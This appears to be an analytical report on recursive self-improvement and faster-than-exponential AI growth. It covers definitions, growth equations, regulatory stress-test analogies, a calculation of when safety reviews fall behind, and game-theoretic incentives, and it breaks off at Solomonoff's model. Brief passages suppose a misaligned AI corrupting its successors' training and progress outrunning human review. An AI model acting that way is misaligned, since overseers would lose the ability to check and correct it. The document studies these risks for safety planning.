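# Recursive self-improvement and faster-than-exponential growth as a boundary case for AI safety

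## The hypothetical system and the terms used for it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help even more. In the extreme form, a hypothetical system improves its own successors so fast that first its cognitive capability and then the world's industrial output grow faster than exponentially. Nobody has built such a system, and whether anybody could is an open question. Some of the disagreement about it arises because different authors use the same terms for different things.

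The hypothetical system is, roughly, an AI model that can do the work of the research staff at the company that trains it. The model reads earlier results, proposes changes to how the company trains models, writes the code, runs the experiments and keeps the changes that work. Those changes go into a successor. The successor is a better researcher, so it finds the next improvements sooner, and the model after it arrives sooner again.

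The generation time is the time that one trip round this loop takes, from one improved system to the next. It is different from the time that capability takes to double. If a laboratory releases a new generation every six months, and each is 10 per cent better than the last, capability takes more than three and a half years to double. The growth rate rises only if the percentage gains get larger, the generation time gets shorter, or both.

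The process described so far happens entirely in software, on existing chips. In the full version of the hypothesis, AI systems also design better chips, then run the robots that build chip factories, power plants and more robots. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the financial part of this wider loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output, the extra output pays for more computing hardware and data, and these raise capability again. For the physical part, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who distinguish machines that self-improve (AI does the research) from machines that self-replicate (AI runs production) and expect self-replication alone to raise growth dramatically.

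An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by RSI. An industrial explosion is a similar escalation in physical output, in which AI and robots build factories, chips, power plants and more robots. An intelligence explosion need not lead to an industrial one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that AI becomes very good at the narrow task of improving algorithms but gains much less at the broad range of work that the economy pays for. Software would then improve rapidly while factories changed little.

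### From Good's argument to Yudkowsky's term

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most later writers date to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

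That is nearly the whole argument, and it relies heavily on the word "unquestionably". If a machine beats every human at every intellectual task, then it can probably design something better than human engineers can. The premises don't establish how much better the design would be or how long it would take. In later economic models, the explosion is conditional. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck.

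The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design document whose glossary defines "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Cunningham's survey, which lists definitions by date, dates the phrase slightly too late by crediting it to a 2007 book chapter by Yudkowsky.

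Yudkowsky lists self-improvement and recursive self-improvement (RSI) as separate items. A program that rewrites its own code to run faster has improved itself, but the process becomes recursive only when the rewritten program is also better at rewriting. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, similarly treats RSI as software that gets better at improving itself. He also grades self-improving software, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) adopt his scheme in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. The lowest grade covers programs that merely alter themselves, as some computer viruses do. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the method of improvement. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong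 RSI.

Yudkowsky pictured one program working on itself, while most current discussion is about a company whose AI models do the research that leads to its next model. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects to calling the latter recursive self-improvement (RSI). He argues that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant a running AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, whereas OpenAI's plans for huge numbers of automated researchers describe automated AI research. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes "easy" RSI, where AIs replace human researchers, from "hard" RSI, where an AI produces a more efficient version of itself with the same memories and goals.

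The distinction matters for more than terminology. A program that edits itself in memory might produce a new generation in minutes. Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", a passage to superintelligence in days or hours, relies on speeds of this kind. A laboratory that has to train each successor from scratch needs many chips and much more time. Each successor is also a new system, which may not share the goals of the old one.

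### Four claims under one name

Public usage is looser still. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do, compared how people use the term in a published note. Everyone they looked at uses RSI to mean that models' capabilities feed back in some way into improving models. Some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous development. Clark has also used the term more broadly. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity begins to compound. People can therefore disagree about whether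 RSI has begun even when they agree on the facts.

The two researchers are also authors of the economics paper, and they decided against using RSI as a technical term at all. The paper separates four things instead:

- Feedback. What a system puts out today becomes an input to it tomorrow. Most technologies arguably qualify, and AI has done so for a long time.
- Automatable research. AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost.
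- Self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.
- Infinity in finite time. Capability, in the equations, passes every bound before some fixed date.

People easily infer one of these from another, but none of these inferences is reliable. Feedback can exist but be weak. Even AI that could do all the research might not be doing it, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs. "AI R&D automation" refers to the share of the work that AI systems actually do. A company could automate every research job and still see progress slow if each discovery made the next one harder to find by more than the improvement in AI could offset.

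Full automation is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for self-sustaining acceleration. A laboratory with a fixed human staff could, in principle, achieve it if AI kept multiplying what those people got done.

Acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one component of the training process until a component it cannot improve limits further progress. Even if acceleration never stops, output need not become infinite. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

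Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" as capability going to infinity in finite time, but many other authors mean only a very rapid rise in capability. From here on, this report uses the weaker sense. It also uses RSI in the broad sense of AI systems contributing to more capable AI systems, whether or not humans still take part, and refers to the stronger claims by their own names.

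### Shapes of growth

The word "exponential" describes a pattern of growth, though people often use it to mean "fast". The pattern is easiest to see in how long each successive doubling takes. The four invented quantities below all start at the same level and take a year to double for the first time.

| | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential, never infinite | Super-exponential and singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
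| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Third doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| Fourth doubling | 96 months | 12 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Ten doublings in all | 1,023 years | 10 years | about 35 months | just under 24 months |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising without limit, so the quantity eventually overtakes any exponentially growing one, whatever that one's growth rate or head start.

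In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) never add up to more than 24 months, so the growth is singular, meaning that an unlimited number of doublings fits inside a finite period, here two years. In the column next to it, the doubling times also shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum has no upper limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date.

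Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call the singular pattern hyperbolic growth in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. They regard RSI as the only factor that could in principle produce such growth in AI. They also note that in finite natural systems, frictions typically reduce growth rates far before the singularity, so the curve becomes S-shaped. Nobody knows where those frictions begin for automated AI research.

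The two super-exponential columns are identical for the first two doublings. An ordinary exponential whose doubling time dropped once, from twelve months to six, and then stayed there would also match them. A short run of shrinking doubling times is therefore weak evidence about which curve a quantity follows.

### The measuring terms

Economists measure the strength of a feedback loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.4 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capable AI finds new improvements 0.8 per cent faster, the loop from algorithms through AI and back has a strength of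 0.4. In the software models of Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one, and gradually fizzles out if they add up to less.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. It excludes the compute a laboratory uses for experiments and inference compute, which is used to run models after training. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

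Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They add that a fuller account would also consider what models can do with their skill at prediction. Better algorithms have much the same effect as extra chips because they allow more to be done with the same hardware, which is why a loop that runs purely through software is conceivable.

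Capability is the hard one to measure. Cunningham and colleagues name two common measures and say that both have flaws. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into a single score per model. Its statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be placed on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

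The time horizon comes from METR. Testers give a model many tasks for which they know or have estimated how long a skilled person needs. The model tends to succeed less often as tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

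Whether capability is growing faster than exponentially depends on the unit used to measure it, so any such claim has to name the unit. A time horizon is a length of time and can double. ECI points have no natural zero, so "twice the score" has no clear meaning. A steady gain in ECI points could accompany an exponential rise in the time horizon.

A boundary case is an extreme but definable scenario that analysts use to test whether a safety argument or plan still holds, without claiming that it is likely. The boundary case here is an AI system that does all the research on its successors and keeps accelerating without added outside inputs. Its growth is faster than exponential and, in the purest version, singular, meaning that the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. The gains spread from software to chips, power, robots and factories.

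## Why safety analysis uses an extreme case it does not predict

Regulators in older industries routinely plan for events they don't expect. In the United States, a company that wants a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear power plant has to show that the plant would cope with what the NRC calls design-basis accidents. The NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines one as a "postulated accident" that a facility must withstand without losing the systems that keep the public safe. "Postulated" means that analysts assume the accident has happened and work out the consequences, without first having to show that it is likely.

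The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) uses the same method for choosing a reactor site. The applicant assumes an accident at least as hazardous as any credible one, which has usually meant a substantial meltdown of the core, and then calculates how much radiation would reach people nearby. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history of the rule, the limits date from 1962: 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid, for someone who spends two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area. If the calculated doses exceed the limits, the applicant needs a bigger exclusion area, a better containment building or another site.

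Analysts also make conservative assumptions, setting each uncertain input towards the harmful end of its range. One study in the NRC's files calculates the releases from most types of accident twice, as a "maximum" and a "realistic" case. Comparing the two shows how much of the larger figure comes from caution.

Bank regulators also use severe recessions they do not predict. In its 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve (2026) put 32 large banks through a hypothetical global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points, to a peak of 10 per cent. It estimates each bank's losses, revenue and remaining capital, and uses the results to help set how much capital the bank must hold. In its announcement, the Federal Reserve says that the scenarios "are not forecasts". The regulators also publish a milder baseline scenario, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation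 describes as in line with a survey of private forecasters, in a statement quoted in regreport.info's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026).

One known weakness of the method is that a bound covers only the hazards that analysts thought of and took seriously. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* describes accident sequences that designers judged too unlikely to consider fully. In 2011 the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan withstood an earthquake stronger than its designers had allowed for, but the tsunami came over the seawall.

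The other weakness of using an extreme case is that people mistake it for a prediction. The Reactor Safety Study, completed in 1975 under NRC sponsorship, estimated that the consequences of reactor accidents would be smaller than people had been led to believe. It attributed that belief to earlier studies that had "deliberately maximized" their estimates.

Critics see the same danger in talk of self-improving AI. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls RSI a speculative concept and the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. Salvaggio was writing days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A scenario in which a company's product outgrows everything else could plausibly help the company sell shares, even if the scenario's writers call it hypothetical.

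A stress test doesn't make a recession more believable, but I think this comparison only partly supports the claim that a boundary case for AI needn't make explosive growth more believable.

Readers can compare the Federal Reserve's scenario with experience, because American unemployment has reached 10 per cent several times since 1980. They can't do the same for self-sustaining acceleration in AI, which nobody has observed, so they have only the author's word that the scenario is a test and not a forecast.

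### Prediction, worst plausible case, upper bound and limit

A prediction needs evidence that the event is likely. Most of Salvaggio's case is against treating an intelligence explosion as a prediction. He argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, and that such gains don't show that models are acquiring everything else they would need to improve themselves. He holds this view despite METR's November 2026 estimate that AI assistance accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. If he is right, an intelligence explosion is a poor prediction, but it could still be a good test of a safeguard.

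A worst plausible case is the most harmful event that the analyst still finds credible. Nuclear regulators called this the "maximum credible accident", meaning that no other credible accident in the plant's lifetime would have worse consequences. A self-improving system can serve as the worst plausible case if the analyst gives it a finite speed, such as ten times the historical pace of AI progress, though people will argue about whether that speed is credible.

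An upper bound is a value that the real quantity cannot exceed. A reactor core can't release more radioactive material than it contains, so an analyst who assumes that all of it escapes has an upper bound on the release, however the accident unfolds. A comparable bound for AI would have to start from physical quantities, such as the number of chips, the electricity available to run them and the time each calculation takes.

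A mathematical limit is what a formula approaches when one of its terms goes to an extreme, as when physics students set friction to zero. The singular growth curve is a limit of this kind.

The singular curve does not provide a useful upper bound on progress. Its infinite endpoint rules nothing out, because every physical quantity is finite. Before that point, a real system could still exceed the curve, for example by getting ahead in the first month after one lucky discovery and falling behind later. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use an equation of this type but reject its infinite result as impossible, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

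The limit is useful for testing whether a safeguard depends on speed. If the safeguard would still work at unlimited speed, it doesn't. If it would fail, the analyst can slow the imagined system down and look for the speed at which the safeguard starts to work again.

### Finding the speed at which a review fails

The argument for analysing an extreme case without predicting it starts from disagreement about whether it will happen. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D* (2026), researchers at frontier laboratories and academics disagreed about whether growth would become explosive. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the start of a self-improvement loop where others see ordinary use of tools. More data may narrow the disagreement, but companies and governments may have to act before then.

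An explosion could cause very large harm, and some safeguards would fail only above a certain speed of progress. An analyst can work out that speed without settling how likely it is. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* takes this approach by examining what happens if AI research becomes automated "rather than how soon or whether at all". It tries to estimate how much research output people would then have to supervise.

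Suppose a company's safety review of each new model takes 90 days, and the company keeps developing AI during the review. A "year of progress" here means the amount AI advanced in a typical past year.

| Pace of AI progress | Progress during a 90-day review |
|---|---|
| Historical pace | 0.25 years |
| Twice the historical pace | 0.5 years |
| Ten times the historical pace | 2.5 years |
| Singular growth, asymptote 60 days away | No finite amount |

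Suppose also that a review is out of date once the company's newest system is more than half a year of progress, at the historical pace, ahead of the one under review. A three-month review can then keep up with progress at no more than twice the historical pace (0.5 / 0.25 = 2). At ten times the historical pace, the company would have to finish the review in about 18 days.

In the singular case, the 90-day review ends a month after the modelled curve has passed every finite level. Even shorter reviews can't keep up if they follow the event. A company that ran ten-day reviews back to back would finish five before the asymptote, and modelled progress during the sixth would be unlimited.

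Safeguards have to exist before progress accelerates, a lesson from the extreme case that also applies to milder ones. If a company needs six months to build a monitoring system and starts only when it notices a tenfold acceleration, five years' worth of progress at the earlier pace will occur before the system works. If the pace has only doubled, one year's worth will occur in that time, which is less alarming but still a reason to start early.

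The extreme case leaves no time to respond, but this does not hold when progress is fast but finite. In a 90-day period at ten times the historical pace, a manager can still halt a training run on the second day. Faster reviews also help at any finite pace. At ten times the historical pace, a nine-day review covers the same 0.25 years of progress that a 90-day review covers now.

The failure also depends on the company continuing to develop AI while the reviewers work. If it pauses until they finish, its systems don't advance during the review, however fast they could have improved. The example is therefore mainly an argument for completing the review before starting work on the next generation. This protects against the company's own systems, provided they stay under its control, but it doesn't prevent a competitor from continuing.

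The review calculation gives the speed at which review breaks down, but not how much to spend guarding against that. It therefore avoids a problem with reasoning from extremes, where multiplying even a tiny probability by an unlimited harm seems to justify any expense. Deciding which weaknesses to fix still requires probabilities, or at least a judgement about which cases are credible. Nuclear regulators have an established practice for making that judgement. AI developers and governments have no agreed equivalent, so a boundary case can expose a weakness without showing that fixing it is worth the money.

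### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. It has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

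They expect AI systems to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better AI system for research almost at once, whereas new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

Chan and colleagues estimate the potential AI workforce by dividing the number of tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the number a model produces while working on a research task. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion a day, and models averaged about 500,000 in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if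 the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present systems. It also counts text, which is a weak guide to discoveries. Chan and colleagues note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

They then estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with about 40 months at a constant pace. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. A 90-day review would fall in the third row of the table above.

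This result depends on the feedback staying as strong as central estimates from past data suggest, and on no other bottleneck appearing. Chan and colleagues discuss several possible bottlenecks. New ideas may become harder to find, researchers may run short of computing power for experiments or data for training, and some tasks may resist automation. Training runs, which can now take three months or more, may set a minimum time between generations of AI systems. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and they judge that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level an explosion would require, though newer systems are probably approaching it. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) does mention, well below its headline, that they consider an explosion far from certain.

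Speed matters less if defences accelerate as much as threats do. Chan and colleagues think this is possible in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, but harder in biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time.

They also fear that people who take less part in AI research would lose the chance, and eventually the skill, to notice problems. A misaligned system, one with aims its developers did not intend, could then corrupt the training of its successors. Their third concern is about power. A state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one before courts, legislatures or rivals could respond.

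The recommendations follow from the need to prepare in advance. Governments should consider:

- Requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between human staff, experiments and AI labour. Independent evaluators could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company. The authors cite the NRC and a US banking regulator as models.
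- Setting conditions for continued development, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Governments would also prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres and to verify international agreements.
- Writing emergency plans for several extreme scenarios, strengthening defences against misuse, and making sure that government use of AI stays within the law.

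The limit on capability growth best matches the lesson of the review example because it restores a fixed relation between progress and the time available to examine it. Chan and colleagues don't propose a number for the limit, and they acknowledge that an intelligence explosion still needs to be defined precisely enough to detect. They also warn that a government could abuse the power to limit growth by slowing every company except one it favours.

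El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that even discussing such measures does harm. He separates observable risks, such as lost jobs, biased systems and concentrated corporate power, from speculative ones, including RSI. In his view, attention to speculative risks diverts money and policy effort, lets dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and persuades the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future catastrophe.

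He argues in part that sustained self-improvement had never occurred by November 2025, which is still a fair description of the strong forms of RSI. Some of his supporting evidence is weaker. He notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. His evidence also predates most of the automation that Anthropic reported in 2026.

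Defenders of extreme scenarios can answer that some precautions also address present harms. Outside auditors and incident reports would help to expose biased or insecure systems today, and checks on the power of AI companies address one of El Louadi's own concerns. But other precautions, such as a tool for pausing a data centre, do nothing for someone who has lost a job, and legislators have limited time. His worry about dominant firms also remains, because senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped to write the September paper.

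### Conitzer's missing framework and his two-player game

The game theorist Vincent Conitzer doubts that anyone has described the extreme case well enough to plan for it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he recounts an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his group was asked to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. One person declined because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

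Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of current AI, still largely confined to computers. Others imagined AI that runs robot factories and builds new ones, but reasons in ways people can follow. A third possibility is AI that understands the world through concepts beyond human grasp. People could not give useful feedback on its decisions, just as a dog could not advise its family on whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer knows of no good argument for expecting one of these outcomes over another.

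One difficulty with the boundary case is that the review example specifies how fast a system improves but not what it can do. A plan that suits a purely digital system could be useless against one that controls factories. Analysts can describe both of these systems and test plans against each. They can't do this for a system whose actions nobody could understand, though they can conclude that a plan relying on human judgement of those actions would fail.

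He is more definite about the incentives. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts it gets a benefit of 1, and the other gets no benefit from it. Each RSI process also causes an expected damage of *r* to each player. The table gives one player's payoff. In the first three numerical columns, two processes do twice the damage of one, while in the last column a second process adds no damage.

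| Who starts RSI | Payoff when damage adds up | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 | *r* = 3/2, damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2*r* | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| This player only | 1 − *r* | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| The other player only | −*r* | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting RSI changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If *r* is below 1, both players therefore start. If it is also below 1/2, both end up better off than if neither had started. Between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had started. Above 1, starting RSI hurts the player who does it, so neither should.

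The last column applies to players who instead believe that RSI is either safe or fatal, no matter who starts it or how many do. With *r* = 3/2, a player should hold back if its rival does. If the rival has already started, the player does better to start too, because holding back would not prevent the damage and starting brings the benefit. Mutual restraint and mutual participation are therefore both stable. This is a Stag Hunt, and here the players need mutual confidence more than a way to punish cheating.

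Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would stop lighting candles if the other stopped, yet both might keep lighting them out of habit because small candles had never caused a fire. He suspects that AI companies may be in a similar position, each expecting the others to pursue RSI because they all pursued less ambitious AI. He thinks the truth about the damage probably lies between his two versions, and he doesn't claim to know *r*.

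The players in this game also choose only once and cannot change course after seeing what the other has done. That fits the singular case, where one side's lead would be too large to close before the other could react. At twice or even ten times the historical pace, each side would have time to inspect the other's data centres, stop if the other stopped, and resume if it cheated. Agreements that look hopeless in a single round can hold under those conditions, but only if the means of inspection are already in place.

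## The mathematics of growth faster than exponential

Whether a rival or a regulator has time to react depends on how the speed of progress changes as AI improves. The simplest equation for this links the speed of improvement to the capability that AI has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* is a measure of capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and the constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* measures the strength of the feedback, since 1 per cent more capability makes improvement about *r* per cent faster. Economists derive *r* from how much each extra researcher contributes and how quickly good ideas run out, as the next section explains.

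The solution depends on whether *r* is below, equal to or above 1. With A₀ as the starting capability:

- If *r* is below 1, A = [A₀^(1 − r) + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r)). Capability grows as a power of time. An *r* of 0 gives a straight line and an *r* of 1/2 gives a quadratic curve. The percentage growth rate falls towards zero.
- If *r* equals 1, A = A₀e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If *r* is above 1, A = A₀ / [1 − (r − 1)kA₀^(r − 1)t]^(1/(r − 1)). The square bracket starts at 1 and shrinks steadily to zero. Dividing by it makes capability infinite at a finite date.

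That blow-up date is the moment when the bracket reaches zero:

t\* = 1 / (k(r − 1)A₀^(r − 1))

If *k* and A₀ are both 1 and time is measured in years, capability becomes infinite after one year when *r* is 2, two years when *r* is 1.5, and ten years when *r* is 1.1. The table compares three values of *r* close to 1.

| Capability after | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
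| 5 years | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 years | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After a year the three curves are almost indistinguishable, and after ten years one of them no longer has a finite value.

When *r* is above 1, each doubling of capability takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The fraction is one half when *r* is 2, as in the singular column of the table in the first section. In Chan and colleagues' scenario it is 76 per cent, which corresponds to an *r* of about 1.4. If this pattern continued, capability would reach infinity after about 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling.

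### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If the speed of improvement follows a power law, kA^r, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. Ord replaces kA^r with an unspecified function, f(A), which gives the speed of improvement at each level of capability, A.

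At level *A*, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time that the whole climb takes:

t\* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, the growth is singular. If it is infinite, capability may still rise without limit, but it stays finite at every date. The rule f(A) must also stay above zero as capability rises, since capability would otherwise stall. Super-exponential growth is a weaker condition that requires only that the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rise without limit.

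The rule f(A) = A·log(A) produces growth that is super-exponential but not singular. The percentage growth rate is log(A), which has no upper limit. But the integral of 1/(A·log(A)) is log(log(A)), which also has no upper limit, so capability never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is A₀^(e^t), an exponential inside an exponential. Starting from 2, capability is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. The doubling times shrink roughly as they do in the never-infinite column of the table in the first section.

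Few growth rules fall between exponential growth and singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. If the growth rate A·log(A) is multiplied by log(log(A)), A still stays finite at all times, and the same is true if the pattern continues with further logarithms. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes the growth singular.

Ord thinks A·log(A) could describe a real process. For example, *A* could be the number of AI researchers, with each contributing in proportion to log(A) because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had earlier favoured the same rule, partly because he found infinite knowledge in a finite world hard to explain. Ord concedes that the range is narrow and that AI could easily fall outside it if ideas became harder to find.

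Singular growth can be slower than non-singular growth over periods that matter to people. The rule f(A) = A^1.001 is singular, but starting from 2 it takes about 999 years to reach infinity. After four years it has reached only about 110, while the non-singular rule A·log(A) has reached 27 quadrillion. Safety planners therefore need estimates of when capability will pass particular levels, which the classification doesn't provide.

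### Generation time

The equations so far assume that each improvement contributes to the next one immediately. In a real laboratory, an improvement contributes only after a full generation time.

The delay makes a large difference. If dA/dt = A² and capability starts at 1, it becomes infinite after one year. A delayed version applies the same rule once a quarter, adding 0.25·A² each time.

| Time | Capability, updated quarterly |
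|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 3 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 1.64 |
| 9 months | 2.31 |
| 12 months | 3.65 |

When the continuous curve reaches infinity, the quarterly version has grown less than fourfold. Monthly updates would bring it to about 6.9. The effect is similar but much smaller for bank interest. At 100 per cent a year, quarterly compounding multiplies a deposit by 2.44 and continuous compounding by 2.72.

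Capability still grows explosively in the quarterly process, reaching about 3,200 at the end of the second year and a 48-digit number at the end of the third. But it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many quarters fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any rule f(A), however steep, as long as the updates come at fixed intervals.

For a discrete process to be singular, the intervals between steps must shrink. Ord gives each pass through the loop its own generation time and proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the total gain in capability is unbounded.

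If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations can finish by any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. This happens whenever generation times have a minimum, whether it is a year or a second. A limit on total gains also rules out a singularity. If all future gains add up to 10 points, even infinitely many generations within a year raise capability by no more than 10 points. When both of the theorem's conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date and raise capability above any given level.

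Even very large gains per generation can't make capability infinite in a finite time if generation times shrink too slowly. Ord gives the example of a process whose generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with each generation multiplying the current capability, A, by 2^A. If the unit is a year and capability starts at 1, it grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in a little over two years. It never reaches infinity, because the sum of the generation times grows without limit.

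He compares it with a process in which generation number *n* takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to capability. This process reaches infinity after about 101 years, but takes about 64 years to gain its first 100 points. For safety planning, the process that stays finite is much more alarming.

Doubling time can't replace generation time in this test. Suppose a laboratory produces one generation a year, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Dividing each year by the number of doublings in it gives average doubling times of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The singular curve in the first section has the same doubling times. But the laboratory goes through one doubling of 12 months, two of 6 months, four of 3 months and eight of 1.5 months, so each group still takes a full year.

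### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The idea that AI could shorten its own design cycle is more than forty years old. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. He reasoned that if machines added as many artificial computer scientists as there were human ones, the doubling would take two years.

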